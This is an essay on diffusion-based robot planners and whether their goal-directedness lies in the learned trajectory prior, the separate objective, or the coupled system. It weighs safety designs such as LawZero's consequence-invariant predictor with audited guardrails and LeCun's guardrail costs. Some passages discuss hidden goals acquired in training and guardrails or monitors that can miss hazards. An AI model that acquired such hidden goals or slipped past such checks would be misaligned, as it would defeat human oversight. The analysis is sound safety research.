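# Where agency lies in planners that join a learned trajectory model to a separate objective

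## How a diffusion planner is built and why its agency is disputed

A planner is a program that works out a machine's actions before the machine carries them out. Warehouse robots, robot arms and self-driving cars all use planners. In the classical design, an engineer writes down how the machine moves, adds a function that scores outcomes, and runs a search for the sequence of actions with the best score. Since 2022, researchers have developed an alternative based on diffusion models, the generative neural networks best known for producing images. They train such a model on records of past behaviour until it can produce new behaviour that resembles the records. A separate function then scores plans and steers the model towards plans that score highly.

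There are two competing descriptions of such a planner. In the first, the model only predicts what tends to happen, and everything goal-directed about the system comes from the scoring function. In the second, the agent is the combined system as it runs, and no component is an agent by itself. The choice matters for AI safety because some proposals depend on keeping a powerful predictor separate from whatever sets the goals. Judging between the descriptions takes some knowledge of what the components do, and they don't divide neatly into a model and a goal.

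### Learning to denoise trajectories

A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions over a planning horizon. For a wheeled warehouse robot, the state at each moment might be four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, and the action might be two numbers for the motor commands. A plan of 32 moments is then a table with 6 rows and 32 columns.

In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced Diffuser, the planner from which the present family descends. They objected that when engineers plug a learned model of the dynamics into a strong optimiser, as in earlier work, the optimiser tends to return plans that exploit the model's mistakes. They therefore moved most of the planning into the model, so that drawing a sample and making a plan become almost the same operation. Diffuser treats a table of states and actions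 roughly as an image model treats a grid of pixels.

Training starts from a recorded trajectory τ⁰ and spoils it on purpose. The training program picks a noise level i between 1 and N, draws Gaussian noise ε of the same shape as the table, and mixes the two:

τⁱ = √c(i) · τ⁰ + √(1 − c(i)) · ε

The coefficient c(i) falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the recording survives. A neural network ε_θ receives the spoiled table and the level i, and has to guess the noise. The loss is the squared error of the guess, averaged over recordings, noise levels and draws of noise:

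L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖²

That formula doesn't include reward, so a recording of a robot that delivered its parcel counts the same as one of a robot that stood idle.

A network that predicts noise can generate trajectories because its prediction, with the sign reversed and divided by √(1 − c(i)), approximates the gradient of the log-probability of noisy trajectories, as *DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) explains. This gradient points in the direction that makes a table look more like the data. The sampler starts from pure noise and moves down through the noise levels. At each level, it uses the network's prediction to compute the mean μ of a Gaussian over slightly cleaner tables, then draws from that Gaussian. After N rounds, the result is a plausible trajectory. The trained model thus defines a probability distribution over whole trajectories, based on the training data, called the trajectory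 prior p(τ).

Diffuser fills in all moments of the plan at once. Janner and colleagues point out that decisions depend on the future, and a model that predicted one step after another could not easily let a destination shape an early move. The network is a U-Net, an architecture common in image generation, with convolutions that run along the time axis. Each convolution covers only neighbouring moments, so a single round can do little more than make nearby steps fit each other. It takes many rounds to make the whole route coherent. The length of the plan depends only on the size of the initial noise table, so users can change the length after training.

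### Steering the samples

An unguided sample is a plausible trajectory and nothing more. To get useful ones, Janner and colleagues sample from a perturbed distribution:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the product is rescaled to make the probabilities sum to one. The function h can encode an observation, a required destination or a reward. For a required destination, h is zero on every trajectory that misses it. For a reward, h is usually exp(αJ(τ)), where J is the objective, also called the guidance function, which comes from outside the prior and assigns each trajectory a score. The guidance strength α sets how strongly J changes the probabilities. Guided sampling draws trajectories from the prior while using J to shift each sampling step, with the aim of sampling from the normalised form of p(τ)·exp(αJ(τ)). When α = 0, this distribution is the prior itself. When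 α is positive, scoring one point more than another trajectory multiplies a trajectory's probability relative to the other by e^α.

The same distribution maximises the expected score minus a penalty, E_q[J] − (1/α)·KL(q‖p), among all distributions q over trajectories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far q departs from the prior p, and raising α reduces the penalty for a given departure. An and Zhou prove the corresponding result for distributions over single actions.

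The planner can sample toward this target because taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The gradient of log p̃ is the gradient of log p, which the denoising network supplies, plus α times the gradient of J. *Non-Prehensile Multi-Object Placement with Mobile Robots via Diffusion-Based Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses this decomposition for robots that move objects without grasping them, with exp(−cost) as h. However, J applies to finished trajectories, while the sampler needs a gradient at partly noisy ones. Practical methods approximate that gradient, so their samples only approximately follow the target distribution.

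The exponential comes from a framework called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as conditioning on evidence. For each moment t, it introduces a yes-or-no variable O_t, meaning "this step was optimal", and stipulates that p(O_t = 1) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)), where r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a trajectory, given that every step was optimal, is proportional to p(τ) times the exponential of the total reward. (Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative; for plans of fixed length, one can subtract a constant from the rewards, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.) Someone stipulates that every step was optimal, rather than observing it, and this stipulation introduces the goal. Roboticists still reason this way. *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning*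 (2026), for example, takes its target distribution from planning as inference. The notation is convenient, but it represents a goal and a belief in the same form, which contributes to the dispute about agency.

Diffuser's planning algorithm puts the guided sampler inside an outer program:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Fill a table with pure noise. This is the first draft of the plan.
3. Run the denoising network on the draft to get the mean μ of a slightly cleaner plan.
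4. Shift that mean by αΣ∇J(μ), which is the gradient of the objective at μ, scaled by the guidance strength and by the noise covariance Σ of the current level. Draw the next draft from a Gaussian around the shifted mean.
5. Overwrite the first state of the draft with s, so that the plan begins where the robot is. Go back to step 3 until all N noise levels are done.
6. Execute the first action of the finished plan, then return to step 1.

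The replanning loop is the outer program that executes an action, observes the result and plans again. The coupled system is the prior, objective, sampler and replanning loop running together. J enters this system through a single term in step 4, but J can still be complex. For their locomotion experiments, Janner and colleagues trained a second neural network on the same recordings to predict cumulative reward, and used that network's gradient as ∇J. For mazes, they used no score, only the constraint that the plan start and end in given places.

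Planners of 2025 and 2026 keep this outline but change many of the details. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 6,000 diffusion models. They found that a Transformer mostly beats the U-Net, and that sampling a batch of unguided plans and letting a learned critic pick one can beat gradient guidance. They also found that complicated robots do better with plans made of states alone, which require an extra network, the inverse-dynamics model, to work out which action leads to the next planned state. The driving planner in *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates up to eight candidate trajectories, each covering eight seconds, commits one to the controller and replans. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) stays closer to the original because a user writes J at test time for a prior that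 somebody else trained. Jeon, Min and Park note that the best α varies between tasks even within one maze. Critics now also steer pretrained robot policies, as in *VaLoP* (2026). Some planners called "guided" have no separate objective in the guidance. In *Diffusion Forcing Planner*, for example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steer a car's future path with its own recent path to keep the motion smooth.

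### Four routes through a warehouse

In a small example, a warehouse robot holds a parcel, and its prior covers just four trajectories: waiting, going to the charger, delivering by the corridor, and delivering through an area where people work. The objective scores only delivery speed.

| Route | Prior p(τ) | Score J(τ) | Guided, α = 1 | Guided, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
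| Go to the charger | 0.30 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| Deliver by the corridor | 0.19 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Deliver through the work area | 0.01 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Setting α = 1 multiplies the corridor's 0.19 by e (about 2.72) and the work area's 0.01 by e² (about 7.39), and leaves the other two routes unchanged. Dividing each result by their total, 1.39, gives the new probabilities. The robot now delivers about 42% of the time instead of 20%, mostly by the corridor. At α = 5 the multipliers are about 148 and 22,026, and the work area route, which made up one recording in a hundred, now has a probability of about 88%. The two delivery routes are equally likely when e^α = 19, at α ≈ 2.94, and above that the work area is the more likely one. This reversal requires changing only α, not the prior or the objective.

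The table shows the exact target distribution because four options don't require a sampler. A real planner would introduce errors.

### The two views

As a working definition, agency means selecting actions because of their expected effects on a goal. It does not imply consciousness or desire. A robot that takes a corridor because the plan through it scores higher on delivery has agency in this sense. Taking the same corridor because robots in the recordings usually did so would not qualify it, even if it moved identically.

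The objective-only view holds that the prior is a pure predictor and that the system's agency lies only in the objective. The best argument for this view is about training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes it for a different sort of system, one that assigns probabilities to statements in natural language. The paper separates predicting what agents will do from being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence events. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor does not become such an agent if its training depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and if the consequences of deploying a prediction never feed back into training. Any agency the finished system needs then goes into explicit, auditable code around the predictor. Diffuser's denoising loss meets the feedback condition because it compares guessed noise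 with real noise, and nothing that happens in a warehouse afterwards can change it.

A further argument comes from changing the score J while keeping the prior. If J gives 1 to the charger and 0 to everything else, instead of scoring speed, the robot goes to the charger about 98% of the time at α = 5. The behaviour now serves a different end, although the prior's weights are the same. If the end changes with J, it is natural to say that the end is in J. At α = 0, where J has no effect, the robot only reproduces the habits in its training data, in the same proportions.

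This is a serious case, but the training argument is weaker for trajectories than for language. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate people will pick up human drives, so they require most text to be converted from "x" into "someone claimed x" before training. Goals in the data then become evidence about people rather than drives for the model to copy. Trajectory priors such as Diffuser's are trained on recorded actions without this conversion, and their samples are actions too. If the recordings came from purposeful drivers or robots, the samples will look purposeful even with no objective attached. Diffuser can stack blocks without an objective because its demonstrations came from a planner that stacked blocks.

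The whole-system view holds that agency belongs to the coupled system and to none of its parts alone. J only takes a finished table and returns a number. It doesn't propose routes or move the wheels, and a score of 2 for the work area doesn't specify how to get there. Under the working notion, agency requires representing what actions lead to, selecting, and acting. The prior does the representing, the sampler selects under J's influence, and the replanning loop acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence as pillars of agency, and argues that an AI is dangerous as an agent only when all of them are present. Defenders of the objective-only view can use this list to argue that the prior is not an agent, since it has no goal of its own, but the same list also rules out J, which has no intelligence and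 no means to act. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, by Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), likewise argues for studying agency at the level of the system, since interaction can produce abilities that the components lack.

Evidence from working planners partly supports the same view. Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside conventional optimisers and got results no better than random, from which they concluded that Diffuser's effectiveness comes from coupling the model with planning. Pei and colleagues improved the generator of candidates while keeping the selection rule fixed. On a driving score, the best available candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the candidate the planner chose fell slightly, from 89.82 to 89.64. Both results concern performance. They show that the quality of a planner's behaviour cannot be inferred from its components,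 which is a weaker claim than that agency is not located in any of them.

The objective-only view faces a harder problem, because the split between prior and objective is not unique. If the guided probabilities at α = 1 from the table are used as a new prior, with an objective that scores every route 0, the new robot behaves exactly like the old one even though its objective favours no route. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the general point that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world-model with a goal, and shows that a goal can take the form of a probability distribution over what the agent observes. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone which part holds the goal.

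A good reply is that engineers don't need to infer the split from behaviour, because they built it into the code. This holds as long as they kept the reward out of the prior, which not everyone does. In *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2026) weight the denoising loss by each trajectory's reward and add a loss term that pushes generated trajectories towards higher predicted reward. Their planner still has a separate guidance term at sampling time, but that term contains only part of the goal, and the rest is in the trained model.

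The dispute may also be about what the word "agent" means. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior choices, including where to draw the boundary around it. Drawing the boundary around the denoising network gives a different answer from drawing it around the robot. The paper is probably right about the word, but that does not settle the practical question of where people would have to look, and what they would have to change, to keep such a system from doing harm.

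### What safety arguments want from the split

Bengio and colleagues trace much of the worry about advanced AI to agency that nobody specified, meaning goal-directed behaviour that a system acquires in training and that its designers may not detect. A planner with a separate objective seems to avoid this problem. If prediction is harmless and the goals sit in one small module, people can read the module, replace it when it is wrong, or limit its influence without retraining the large model or understanding how it works internally.

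In the four-route example, someone who notices that the route through the work area has probability 0.88 can change the work area's score from 2 to −2. At α = 5, this reduces the route's probability to less than two in a hundred million. The approach is attractive because few interventions on a neural network are as easy or as predictable.

The example also shows what the small module leaves out. An auditor who reads only J finds a function that rewards fast delivery, as the warehouse ordered, and contains no term for people. The hazard depends on the prior as well as on α. If the work-area route had made up one recording in ten thousand, with the corridor taking up the difference, its guided probability at α = 5 would be about 0.07. Somebody has to know that the prior can produce the route before they can write the penalty. Levine's example of a delivery drone has the same structure. The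 drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, but even with a friendly goal it will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers misalignment that arises inside the predictor, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out using the predictor as part of an agentic system.

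## The trajectory prior: what a predictor of purposeful behaviour contains

In the four-route example, the work-area route has a prior probability of 0.01. The number is low because the people who drove the recorded robots rarely chose that route, even though the floor permits it as readily as the corridor. In an identical warehouse with careless operators, the same training might put it at 0.10. The prior may well be only a predictor, but much of what it predicts is people's choices.

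### Dynamics and habits in one distribution

Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write out the distribution that a trajectory model approximates:

p(τ) = p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ)

The dynamics factor p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) describes how the world responds to an action, and the behaviour policy π(aₜ | sₜ) describes how often the demonstrators took that action in that state. Denoising fits the product of the two without separating them. If the world responds deterministically, the dynamics factors are the same for any two feasible trajectories from one starting state, so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on π. In the warehouse, the 19-to-1 ratio between the corridor and the work area would then come only from the operators' habits.

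Janner and colleagues combined the two deliberately. They argue that a planning model needs the distribution of actions as much as the dynamics, and they describe Diffuser as containing both while remaining independent of any reward function. The objective-only view relies on that independence. But even when the loss function leaves out reward, the recordings can still reflect a reward that the demonstrators were pursuing.

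Suppose the demonstrators were noisy optimisers with a score R of their own. Their recordings follow u(τ)·exp(βR(τ)), rescaled, where u describes an aimless controller and β measures how consistently they pursued R. Guided sampling from a prior that fits those recordings aims at

u(τ) · exp(βR(τ) + αJ(τ))

R and J both appear in the exponent, and setting α to zero removes only J. Real demonstrators won't fit the formula exactly. The inherited term, R, is sometimes the safer one. In the warehouse, R includes the operators' caution around people, while J doesn't take people into account.

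Some recent robot models use one network both to predict and to act. *Unified World Models* (2025) describes a diffusion network for the current observation o, an action a and the next observation o′, with separate noise levels for a and o′. If the caller sets o′ to pure noise and denoises a, the network samples from p(a | o), which is a policy. If the caller supplies a clean action and denoises o′, the same weights act as a dynamics model, p(o′ | o, a). The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) covers a family of similar systems, in which control is one way of querying a predictive generator. DreamZero, the system in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), predicts future video and actions together from camera images, the robot's own state and a written instruction. The instruction selects which behaviour to predict, and the prediction serves as the plan. The robot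 executes the predicted actions, and real observations then go back into the network.

A good fit to demonstrations is weak evidence that a model can predict the results of actions nobody demonstrated. *OpenWAM* (2026) trained one model on joint video and action prediction, forward dynamics and inverse dynamics. The model had the lowest dynamics errors of those compared on real demonstrations, but dedicated dynamics models beat it on counterfactual transitions. *OpenWAM* attributes the gap to training for several purposes at once, and cautions that the demonstration figures measure fit, not generalisation.

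### Stacking blocks with no objective

The best direct evidence about goals in the prior comes from Diffuser's block-stacking experiments. Janner and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 demonstrations from PDDLStream, a task planner that combines symbolic planning with sampling. In the unconditional stacking test, where a robot arm had to build as tall a tower as possible, they sampled directly from the prior with no objective. Diffuser scored 58.7, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a perfectly executed stack gets 100. Two reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same demonstrations, BCQ and CQL, scored 0.0 and 24.4.

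With an objective attached, the same weights also scored 45.6 on stacking blocks in a specified order and 58.9 on rearranging them to match a reference. These results show that an objective can redirect the stacking skill the prior had already learned from PDDLStream. They don't measure how much the objective added, because the tasks differ from the one without an objective.

Diffuser's maze data, by contrast, came from a controller that travelled between randomly chosen locations. Each leg had a destination, but no destination dominated the dataset, so the prior contains ways of getting around the maze but no preferred destination. Janner and colleagues had to fix the end of the plan to send the robot to a particular place. When they moved the goal at random in each episode, without retraining, Diffuser averaged 129.4, compared with 119.5 for a fixed goal. (Scores above 100 beat a reference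 expert.) IQL, the strongest competing learner, fell from 47.0 with a fixed goal to 16.9 with random goals, even with an adaptation for changing goals.

The objective-only view therefore fits the maze planner much better than the stacking planner. Both use the same kind of network and the same loss, but they differ in who made the recordings and why.

Plain imitation depends on the demonstrators in a similar way. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy the recorded action in each state, without using reward. In the simulated locomotion results that Janner and colleagues compiled, cloning averaged 51.9 and guided Diffuser 77.5. For the walker, with recordings that included expert runs, cloning scored 107.5 and guided Diffuser 106.9. With replay data of mixed quality, the scores were 26.0 and 70.6. Cloning and Diffuser differ in more than the objective, so the gap between their scores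 only roughly measures the objective's contribution, but it suggests that an objective adds little when the demonstrators were already pursuing the same end.

Lu and colleagues found that unguided sampling, with a critic selecting among the samples, can beat guidance. They propose much the same explanation, suggesting that guidance becomes unnecessary when the data contain enough expert demonstrations. The unguided method did best overall but fell slightly behind one form of guidance in a simulated kitchen, where most recorded trajectories were sub-optimal. The critic still supplies an objective, but it can select only from trajectories sampled from the prior. Ten unguided samples from the four-route prior include at least one delivery about 89% of the time, because a fifth of the recordings were deliveries. If the prior gave deliveries no probability, the critic would have none to select.

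### Does the prior have goals?

Saying that the prior "contains goals" could mean that it predicts goal-directed behaviour, that executing its samples produces goal-directed behaviour, or that the prior itself has goals. The stacking test is strong evidence for the first and good evidence for the second, although a score of 58.7 leaves many failures and the samples have no effect until something moves the arm.

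The test doesn't show that the prior has goals, because it gives no evidence that the prior selects actions for their expected effects. The prior gives stacking a high probability because the demonstrator, PDDLStream, stacked blocks. If PDDLStream had knocked towers over, the same loss would have trained the prior to predict that instead.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for language models. It defines a system as goal-directed if the system favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A classifier that artificially gives double weight to one class meets this definition, while one that follows the evidence does not. A language model isn't goal-directed as a predictor of its training text, but the paper notes that sampling from it still often produces agentic behaviour, "because humans are agents". The same reasoning applies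 to a trajectory prior, which favours the corridor only as much as its recordings did.

I would not put much weight on the origin of the habits alone, though.

People also acquire their aims from a history they didn't choose, and we don't conclude from this that they have none. The origin of the network's apparent aims matters less than whether some part of it compares outcomes and selects between them, or whether it reproduces the results of comparisons the demonstrators made.

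*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) offers some evidence for reproduction. A diffusion policy generates actions from a camera image, without planning ahead or using a separate objective. The researchers hypothesize that such a policy, when trained on a small number of demonstrations, finds the training image closest to the current one and recalls the actions that went with it. When they showed a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it still output an action sequence from the training data. Those movements look skilled, but they serve no goal in the scene. The test is harsh, though, since a system with real goals might also behave absurdly when given nonsense input.

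Memorization can't fully explain trajectory priors either. After training only on straight paths, Diffuser generated V-shaped paths by joining two straight ones where they crossed. Joining paths this way is still far from weighing outcomes. A larger network might learn to predict a planner's output by doing some planning internally, but these experiments neither show this nor rule it out.

### Training that ignores consequences

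*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes two design choices meant to keep a predictor of agents free of goals. The predictor is trained without feedback from deployment, and text is converted into records of who claimed what. LawZero proposes these choices for language, but both are also useful checks on a trajectory prior.

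Bengio and colleagues set a training condition called consequence invariance, under which the loss, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not favour a predictor because of the realised, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The condition still allows the predictor to forecast consequences.

The formal version uses relabellings σ of the future that leave the past unchanged and preserve prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if an update from predictor Q to Q′ and an update from σQ to σQ′ are equally probable. A training signal that rewarded heads would break this symmetry.

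Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The probability of a step right equals the predicted probability, as long as the prediction lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Any prediction in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone can't stop a predictor from steering the marker. Let b(z) be the predicted probability of a step right at position z, minus 1/2. Because left and right are interchangeable here, an invariant predictor must satisfy b(−z) = −b(z). Steering the marker to position 5 from any starting position would require b to be positive at both 3 and −3, which is impossible under this condition. An invariant predictor can still steer the marker towards 0, because the pushes from the two sides mirror each other, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

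The loss and updates of a Diffuser model trained once on a fixed dataset meet the informal requirement, but choosing between trained models can violate it. Lu and colleagues tuned their planner by grid search and by hand, using average reward in online test episodes. This selects models for the consequences of deploying them, if only in simulation. Picking one model out of 6,000 conveys little information, at most about 12.6 bits, but the requirement as written excludes this kind of selection.

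Retraining on the planner's own output is a much larger departure. In *AdaptDiffuser*, Liang, Mu and colleagues (2023) start from a trained prior and use reward gradients to generate synthetic trajectories, including some for tasks absent from the data. They use a rule-based filter to keep those with high reward and consistent dynamics, fine-tune the prior on them, and repeat the process. They argue that retraining is needed because guidance can't fix a plan if the prior's mean is too far from a good trajectory. The method beat Diffuser by 20.8% in mazes and by 27.9% on a new robot-arm task, without further expert data. Because the loop runs on synthetic plans, predicted reward determines what the prior learns, and the actual results of acting have no effect on it.

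If each round of training replaced the data with guided samples, and the network fitted them perfectly, the prior after k rounds would be proportional to p(τ)·exp(kαJ(τ)). In the four-route example, five rounds at α = 1 would give the prior the probabilities in the table's α = 5 column. If an engineer then deleted the objective, the robot would still take the work-area route 88% of the time. AdaptDiffuser adds filtered samples to a pool of data, so its prior would not follow this formula exactly, but its weights come to encode the objective in the same way.

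Online methods also let realised consequences shape the prior. Foffano and colleagues collect data under the current policy, retrain the diffusion model on them, and use guided samples to improve the policy. Their guidance favours actions with a high advantage, meaning a better expected return than the policy's average in that state. They prove that the guided samples correspond to reweighted trajectories from a policy at least as good as the current one. Reward changes the policy, which changes the data the prior learns from. The denoising loss stays the same throughout, so inspecting the loss alone would not reveal reward's influence on the prior.

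Bengio and colleagues let observed consequences enter a later dataset as ordinary contextualised records, so a defender could call each round a new training run on a larger dataset. But they assume the model treats those records as evidence about behaviour, whereas a trajectory prior learns to generate more of the same behaviour.

### Behaviour as evidence

Each record in a contextualised dataset is either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proof, or a communication act, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time. Whether what the source said is true is a hidden variable that the model estimates. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Ordinary training would push a model towards repeating the claim, while contextualised training would teach it more about the people who make it.

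A diffusion planner queries its trajectory model by sampling what a demonstrator would do next, and then does it. This use causes trouble even though the data might seem to need no conversion, since a record such as "Robot 7 turned left at 10:32" is a true measurement. Fornasiere and colleagues want to block queries about what an expert would do at their system's public interface. Their example is a user who asks what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to synthesise LSD.

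Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, compares the intended predictor to a weather model that has no stake in the weather. The comparison fits trajectory models less well, because nobody acts out a weather forecast and weather records don't come from purposeful behaviour.

Engineers could get closer to the data condition by labelling each recording with its driver, instructions and goal, and then querying only the dynamics. Leaving actions out of the plans, as Lu and colleagues recommend for complicated robots, would not be enough, because the sequence of states still shows where the demonstrators went. Using only the dynamics also has a drawback, as Diffuser's failure inside conventional optimisers showed.

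Bengio and colleagues also assume that the dataset is neutral, meaning that nobody constructed it to produce a particular effect when the model is deployed. Robot demonstrations rarely meet this assumption, because engineers usually collect them to train a robot to do the demonstrated task. This purpose is normally harmless, but it enters through the choice of data, so inspecting the training algorithm won't reveal it.

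### Objections to LawZero's case

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online post, disputes the argument even for language, objecting that training on human data brings back a model that can play a malicious character. LawZero's answer is to use contextualisation and to train a network from random weights instead of starting with a pretrained language model. However, Bengio and colleagues give only a list of requirements for contextualisation, not a finished algorithm. They also argue that suitable queries could recover ordinary next-word prediction from a good predictor of this kind. If so, anyone able to make those queries could still sample imitations of people, including their goals. LawZero therefore excludes deliberate misuse from its safety case.

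Another objection is that a capable network might develop a hidden goal by accident, even if training never rewards one. Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm requires a chatbot's safety monitor to wrongly approve 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to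 find any wouldn't establish it.

Bengio and colleagues limit this reply to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. It therefore offers little reassurance about a robot planner, which can injure someone with one bad trajectory.

Researchers also disagree about whether a passive predictor can learn causes. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that observational data can't identify the right causal model without actions or causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. LawZero's design also lets explicit code outside the predictor gather information.

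Trajectory recordings contain actions but may omit the demonstrators' reasons for them. Suppose the warehouse operators drove the robot across the work area only after checking that it was empty, but the recordings contain only the robot's positions, velocities and motor commands. The prior would learn the crossing without the check, and an objective that rewards speed could make the robot cross when people are there.

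## The objective: what it contributes and what an audit of it can show

Someone worried about the warehouse robot crossing the work area would probably look first at the objective, because it is small, an engineer chose it, and changing it doesn't require retraining the prior. The prior already reflects the demonstrators' purposes, so the objective can't be the only source of purposeful behaviour, but the objective controls the robot's goals in a way that the prior does not.

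### Changing the end and changing the route

In the four-route example, the robot goes to the charger if the objective J rewards reaching it instead of delivering quickly. Changing the prior while keeping J fixed has a different effect.

Suppose an engineer replaces the prior with the one from the warehouse with careless operators, where the work-area route has a probability of 0.10 and trips to the charger are correspondingly rarer. At α = 5, the robot still delivers in more than 99.9% of runs, but it goes through the work area about 99% of the time. The new prior changes the robot's route to the same result, whereas changing J altered the result itself.

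Janner and colleagues point out that engineers can also combine rewards by adding their gradients during sampling. A robot that should deliver quickly and save its battery needs one term for each goal, and an engineer can remove either term and see what changes. This supports the objective-only view, because people put each goal into the objective separately.

J can select only among ends that the prior makes available, but that is still a lot of control when the recordings are varied.

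### Two programmes that rely on the separation

LawZero's design puts goals in ordinary code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. The scaffold selects the queries sent to the predictor, may call other tools, and releases or withholds the answers. Training must not favour a predictor for the consequences of its answers, but the scaffold may use predicted consequences, only through explicit criteria that people have audited, mainly safety conditions. The predictor estimates how likely a specified harm is if the system goes ahead, and how likely it is if the system abstains. If going ahead raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, the system withholds its answer, which can trigger a safe fallback.

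In the warehouse example, the predictor might estimate a 2% chance of injury if the robot crosses the work area and a 0.1% chance if it waits. The log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9, a difference of 3.0, so a threshold of 1 would block the crossing.

An auditor could read the threshold and the list of harms in an afternoon. But the code is short because it lists harms as natural-language phrases, such as "someone is injured", and the predictor has to work out which situations they cover. Bengio and colleagues also measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, not against the facts, so an audited guardrail could still let through a hazard that the data don't reveal.

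In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun puts the safety conditions into the function that the planner optimises. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans*, the design's cost module produces a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers immediate problems such as damage to the agent or a breach of a coded rule. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

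LeCun has kept to this position since. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) wanted systems to be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* (2025), he proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only towards the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. He said systems would also need many simple, low-level guardrails, such as not running people over.

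LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, shows where these costs enter the planning. A perception module turns observations into a representation of the current state. A search procedure proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the state that follows each one. Guardrail costs apply to the predicted states along the way, and a task cost applies to the end of the plan. The search then adjusts the actions. If the costs simply add up, it minimises

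C(a₀, …, a_T₋₁) = C_task(s_T) + Σₜ C_guard(sₜ)

In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, a high-level planner reduces the distance to Paris and makes the airport a subgoal. A lower-level planner reduces the distance to the airport. Each level has its own guardrails.

LeCun made his latest statement in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Nam (2026) quotes him in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* asking how anyone could make sure that a system acts safely if it can't predict the consequences of its actions. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) that he expects objective-driven systems to check safety constraints before they act. He conceded that this is not a simple technical task but thought engineers could solve it.

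In one respect, LeCun's design separates the predictor from the objective more cleanly than Diffuser does, because its world model doesn't need to model which actions people usually choose. The model takes an action as input and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation, in line with his advice to abandon generative models. This would keep the demonstrators' habits out of the predictor and leave the goals to the cost functions, much as the objective-only view describes. It would also discard any caution in those habits, so all the caution would have to come from the guardrail costs.

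### Desires and beliefs

Philosophers argued about a similar division long before planners existed. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. It can find the means, but passion has to supply the end. Michael Smith restated the view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), arguing that a motivating reason to act consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief that the act would bring it about. A thirsty person who doesn't know that taps give water has no such reason to turn one on.

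In a planner, J corresponds to the desire, and the prior supplies the beliefs about means. If Smith is right, the objective-only view is wrong as stated, because a desire can't produce action without beliefs about means. Its defenders can still make the narrower claim that J supplies the ends while agency requires both parts, and an audit of J depends only on that claim.

Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, reject Hume's premise and hold that a belief can sometimes motivate a person without a separate desire behind it. If they are right about people, the lack of an objective would not by itself show that a system has no motives. We would still need an argument that a trajectory prior has beliefs that can motivate in this way.

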